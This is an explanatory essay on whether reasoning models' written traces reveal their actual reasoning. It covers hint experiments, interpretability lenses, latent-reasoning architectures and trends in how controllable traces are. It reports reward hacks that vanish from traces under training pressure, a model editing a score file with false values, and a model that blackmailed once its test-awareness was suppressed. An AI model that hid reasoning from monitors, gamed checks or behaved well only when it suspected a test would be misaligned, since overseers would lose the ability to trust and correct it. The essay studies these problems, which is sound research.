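A false cause is more misleading than an omitted one, because a reader who wanted to correct the answer would start counting faulty pens. Some computation always goes unwritten, since a forward pass runs through dozens of layers but produces only one token. The unwritten part can be larger than one multiplication. Models can work around an error in their own text without mentioning it, and a probe can sometimes detect the answer before the trace has discussed it.

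Researchers can't tell from the wording which of these has happened. They first have to establish the cause, for example by removing the note and seeing whether the answer changes, and then check whether the trace mentions it.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2025) tested whether reasoning models' traces acknowledge the hints that change their answers. The team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint made the model switch to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged using it 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

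Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because sampling is random. If 100 answers switch to the hinted option but 20 do so by chance, the hint caused only 80 switches, and 25 acknowledgements would mean a rate of 31%. The team estimated the share of chance switches from how often answers switched between unhinted options, and adjusted its rates to account for them.

Training on the correctness of final answers helped at first, but the rate of acknowledgement levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. Models trained in environments with a planted shortcut to a high reward learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

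These models are now several generations old, so the rates are little evidence about current ones. The experiments also test causes that are especially easy to omit. A model can copy a letter from a hint with almost no computation, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. The transplanted traces described earlier also suggest that a hint may bias many small choices rather than act at one identifiable point.

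More recent evidence comes from training that puts pressure on the trace itself. A passage from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the reward process could see the model's thoughts. At the start of the run, 11.2% of *reward hacks* (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) were missing from the trace, and this rose to 36.4% by the end.

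The model kept hacking. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. In a comparable run where the reward process had no access to the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the trace therefore explains the drop in mentions much better than training in general does, although the run was small and not part of any production model.

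### Work that has to be written down

A model can't do a long enough calculation in a single forward pass, so it has to write out intermediate steps. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, therefore distinguishes traces that rationalise an answer from traces that compute it. Hint experiments mostly test the first kind. When the team made a harmful task hard enough to require written reasoning, the models reasoned about it in the trace, and they needed considerable help to hide that reasoning from a monitor.

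This still seems to hold for GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI tested whether Astra could work on unrelated mathematics problems alongside its main task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra could solve these problems, but a monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics always found the reasoning. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide reasoning it depends on inside ordinary text about something else.

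The essay objects to OpenAI's further conclusion that the risk is largely limited to tasks that need no trace, because a task may need a trace without needing the revealing part of the reasoning to be in it. In the pens problem with the teacher's note, for example, the model might have to write out the multiplication but not its decision to trust the teacher. The mathematics test also favours the monitor, because the monitor was looking for a known kind of content and long calculations are unusually hard to do without writing.

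So a trace is most reliable as a record of intermediate results that the model couldn't have obtained otherwise, and less reliable as a record of motives, preferences and other influences that can act within one pass. Consistent with this, the abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) reports that current frontier models can generally, but not perfectly, be monitored through their traces, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor.

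### The Jacobian lens

To find reasoning that isn't in the text, researchers need to put activations into words. The logit lens does this, but it works poorly in early layers. In July 2026, Anthropic published a refinement of it, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The method starts with a small change to the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$. That change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final layer's vectors, both at the same position and at later ones. A *Jacobian* is the matrix that gives the size of each shift per unit of change. Anthropic's researchers computed it on a thousand prompts resembling ordinary training text and averaged the results:

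$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(x^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l x^{l})\big)$$

If $J_l$ did nothing to the vector, this would be the logit lens again.

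The averaging determines what the readout means. For example, when a model processes the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a pattern for "spider" might be active partway through the model. Strengthening that pattern by one unit might change the scores of two tokens as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Context | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "8" |
|---|---|---|
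| Counting the animal's legs | 1 | 3 |
| Naming the animal | 4 | 0 |
| Describing its web | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

A Jacobian from the first context alone would label the pattern "8", because that is the pattern's main use there, while the average Jacobian across contexts labels it "spider". The readout therefore lists words that an activation tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later, across many contexts. It isn't a forecast of the next token, and a listed word may have no effect on the present answer.

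Each direction in the lens corresponds to one token in the vocabulary, and many concepts take more than one token. The number 419,430 from the base-16 problem would probably be split into several. The researchers describe extensions for longer words and phrases, but the result would still be a list without grammar. If "32" and "42" both appeared in the pens trace, the list wouldn't show which one the model was treating as the product. The readouts are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the token the model is about to write.

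### Testing the silent steps

The spider sentence comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper. Claude answers "8" without writing "spider", but the lens shows the word partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with an equally strong one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

The later layers used the replacement as their input and gave the answer that fits it, which is causal evidence. The readout alone would have been only correlational. In another test, the same swap from "France" to "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency, each to the right one for China. Several lookups must therefore have used the same representation.

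Other readouts show a calculation in progress. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The output contained only that sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

Anthropic calls the set of patterns that the lens can read the *J-space*. It holds only a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents at every position, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multistep reasoning fell to near zero.

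On its own, this removal experiment is less convincing than the swaps. Multistep reasoning may be easier to damage than fluency, so almost any large disturbance might impair it most. A swap tests a more precise prediction, because it succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer. However, the published swaps are illustrations, and the summary doesn't give their success rates.

Much of the model's processing also bypasses the J-space. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made Claude name the language as French and pick Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish, so information about the language must have been available to it in some other form. When the lens is used for monitoring, a word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the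 matching concept has no influence.

The presence of a word can be hard to interpret too. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes this as a sign of what the model intended, but it could also mean that the model recognised, as a reader might, that such edits count as manipulation. The word would be useful to a monitor in either case.

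The evidence about awareness of being tested is better because the researchers intervened. In a staged blackmail scenario like the one described earlier, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the patterns related to being in a test. So its good behaviour depended partly on something a reader of its output might never see.

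The same approach could help explain silent bypass. Suppose someone plants "3 × 14 = 32" in the pens trace and the model continues with "42 − 12 = 30". If the lens showed "42" just before that line, a researcher could swap it for "45". A continuation of "45 − 12 = 33" would show that the model was using a product it had worked out silently. If the line stayed the same, the model probably produced the 42 in some other way.

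### Descriptions in whole sentences

A list of single words can't express "the total should be 42, not 32". *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are meant to produce descriptions that can. Like an SAE, the method compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. A *verbalizer* $V$ turns the activation into a description, and a *reconstructor* $R$ turns the description back into an activation. The basic aim is to make the two activations match:

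$$d = V(x), \qquad \hat{x} = R(d), \qquad \text{minimise } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

A vague description such as "some arithmetic" would give the reconstructor too little to work with, which pushes the verbalizer towards detail.

A description can be false even when the activation can be reconstructed from it accurately. The two networks could develop a private code in which "the dough has doubled" stands for a wrong product. The reconstructor would rebuild the activation perfectly, but a human reader would learn nothing. Starting from ordinary language models makes such an extreme code less likely, but smaller distortions could survive because training doesn't penalize a false detail that has no effect on the reconstruction.

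A capable verbalizer, like a probe, may compute something that the original model did not. It might recover the question from the activation, do the multiplication itself and write "42". The description would then give the correct number of pens but wrongly imply that the model had calculated it.

Researchers can check descriptions without relying on reconstruction error. They can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether someone who doesn't know the goal can identify it from the descriptions. They can also edit a description, for example by changing "42" to "45", pass it through the reconstructor and put the resulting activation back into the model. If the model then continues from 45, that part of the description corresponds to something the model uses. Descriptions written in a private code would usually fail this test, because the reconstructor wouldn't turn the edit into the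 change a reader would expect.

### Models that reason in vectors

In the examples so far, the unwritten work takes place within a pass and then has to squeeze through a token. Some researchers have removed that bottleneck. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta did so in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), with a method called Coconut. In its latent mode, a Coconut model skips the sampling of a token and uses its final vector directly as the next input:

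$$x^{0}_{t+1} = x^{\text{final}}_{t}$$

One token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 can carry at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. The model can use only a fraction of that capacity, but the vector, unlike a token, can represent several possibilities at once.

The team tested the method on GPT-2. On a logic task that requires searching through many connected facts, the latent version was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a version that wrote its steps. On school mathematics, the latent version did worse, scoring 34.1% compared with 42.9%. The results show that a model can learn to do useful sequential reasoning without text, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

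Researchers can still study such a model without the text. They found the reversals described earlier, in which a latent model abandoned one option for another, by reading its intermediate states. They can also pass gradients through the whole chain, because no random sampling interrupts it. But they lose the evidence that they could read without special tools, and they can no longer replace a sentence in a rollout with one of a different meaning.

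*Recurrent depth* is a less drastic change, and models that use it are also called looped transformers. The model still writes tokens but runs some of its layers several times before each one:

$$s_{i+1} = R(e, s_i)$$

Here $e$ represents the input, $s_i$ is the state after $i$ loops, and $R$ is the repeated block of layers. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 3.5 billion parameters with two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after. With 32 loops, a single pass goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. A developer can therefore add loops to allow longer unwritten calculations without making the model bigger.

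### What is known about Astra

Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of Astra's architecture. Several safety researchers were alarmed, since Astra would be the first leading model known to use the technique. OpenAI hasn't published the number of loops or layers. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a response from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

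If that is right, Astra does not reason mainly in vectors. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure). Astra could then run at most about 200 layers in sequence within a pass, while even a 1,000-token trace would allow 200,000, so writing would still add far more depth than looping does. But doubling the depth of a pass could matter for short pieces of reasoning, such as answering a question that needs two or three lookups in a row.

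The essay also shows that Astra's traces are less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because they are shorter. OpenAI's staff attribute the change mainly to greater capability rather than the architecture. The essay questions whether this is the whole explanation, because the drop is larger than earlier trends would suggest. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without the loops.

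*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons for the general decline. Better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and shaping their own reasoning. And they now work in settings where thinking is mixed with tool use and messages to people or other models. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, so training can put pressure on the trace without anyone grading it directly. Google's small run tested only direct pressure on the thoughts, so it doesn't show how much indirect pressure matters.

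### Whether more reasoning is going unwritten

OpenAI's follow-up study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), tracks two proxies for how much a trace reveals. The first is how well a model performs without a trace. The second is *controllability*, the degree to which a model can shape its trace on request. A highly controllable trace is less reliable evidence of the model's reasoning, because the model can change more of what appears in it.

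The study found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve models' performance when they don't write a trace, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls its measures of both imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. The result about architecture slightly complicates the company's account of Astra but doesn't contradict it, since a change that has an effect in general may have had too small an effect to matter in one model.

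Pretraining quality here means *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big)$$

A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 has a perplexity (lower is better) of 8, the same as if it had chosen among eight equally likely tokens each time.

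draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity in a base model goes with more ability to work without a trace after fine-tuning. The post treats the link as causal. Newer models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation between generations can't establish that, but there is a good reason to expect it. Text is full of results whose working the writer left out. To predict "10 bags" after a question about pens, a base model has to do the sum in its activations, and pretraining rewards it for doing so.

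If the link holds, the timing of progress matters. OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November 2026, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the gains in that period came from later stages of training, including training to write long traces. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

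On this account, researchers developed most of the methods for reading traces during a period that was unusually favourable to those methods, because models were getting better mainly by writing more. The evidence is tentative, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through and measured perplexity on a small amount of held-out text. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

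The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, directly measured how long a mathematics task can be, in human working time, before models fail at it without writing out their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the result for Astra at about 30 minutes, while its author would have expected five to nine minutes from the model's general ability. The institute had little time for the tests and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

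Controllability has risen sharply at OpenAI. In March 2026, the company could still report the opposite as good news, in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. These are the shares of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long that each model shaped as instructed:

| Model | Successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
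| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have changed. It reduced controllability in earlier models but increased it during Astra's training. The trend isn't steady across the industry, however. According to Cheng, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any current model, though nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Particular training choices probably matter as much as general capability.

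If training can make traces less informative, it may also be able to make them more so. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a trace $C$ for carrying information about the model's own output $Y$. For a question $X$, one can write this quantity as

$$I(C; Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. If a question leaves two outputs equally likely, a trace that settles which one will follow carries one bit, and a trace that fits both equally well carries none. The reward needs no labels and no monitor, which avoids teaching the model what a particular monitor looks for.

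The team tried it on three models whose traces had become less informative, for instance through training to shorten them, and monitoring improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the trace more relevant to the final answer. But a reader can sometimes predict an output from a trace that omits its cause. From "So they fill 4 bags", a reader can predict the pens model's answer, but the line doesn't mention the teacher's note. The method seems better suited to traces that have become less connected to the output than to omitted causes.

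### What outsiders can examine

Most people who use the strongest models can't apply the methods in the earlier sections to them. Many providers show only a summary of the trace, usually written by another model. A summary may drop the very sentence that changed the answer, and nobody can sample continuations from it. The kind of access a researcher has decides which evidence is available:

| Access | Study the wording | Sample from any prefix | Read and change activations |
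|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the trace | partly | no | no |
| Full trace | yes | no | no |
| Full trace, with the option to edit and continue it | yes | yes | no |
| Model weights | yes | yes | yes |

Independent evaluators sometimes get more access than the public, but only briefly. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for ten business days for its assessment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before publication. OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so outsiders can't repeat the estimate of what it can do without a trace. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how far Astra's traces can be monitored when the model works as an agent.

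Anthropic could apply the Jacobian lens to Claude because it has the model's weights. It also released the code and a demonstration on open models, so researchers elsewhere can check that the method works on those models, but they can't check claims about Claude. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect what a trace reveals. Without access to the developers' models, it's hard for outsiders to tell whether developers have done this.

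Experiments on traces therefore mostly use open models, many with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer early much more often in R1 than in the small models distilled from it, and better pretraining seems to increase how much a model can do in a single forward pass. A small model may have to write down a subtraction that a larger one can do without writing it down. If so, results from small models will tend to overstate how much of the strongest models' reasoning appears in their traces.
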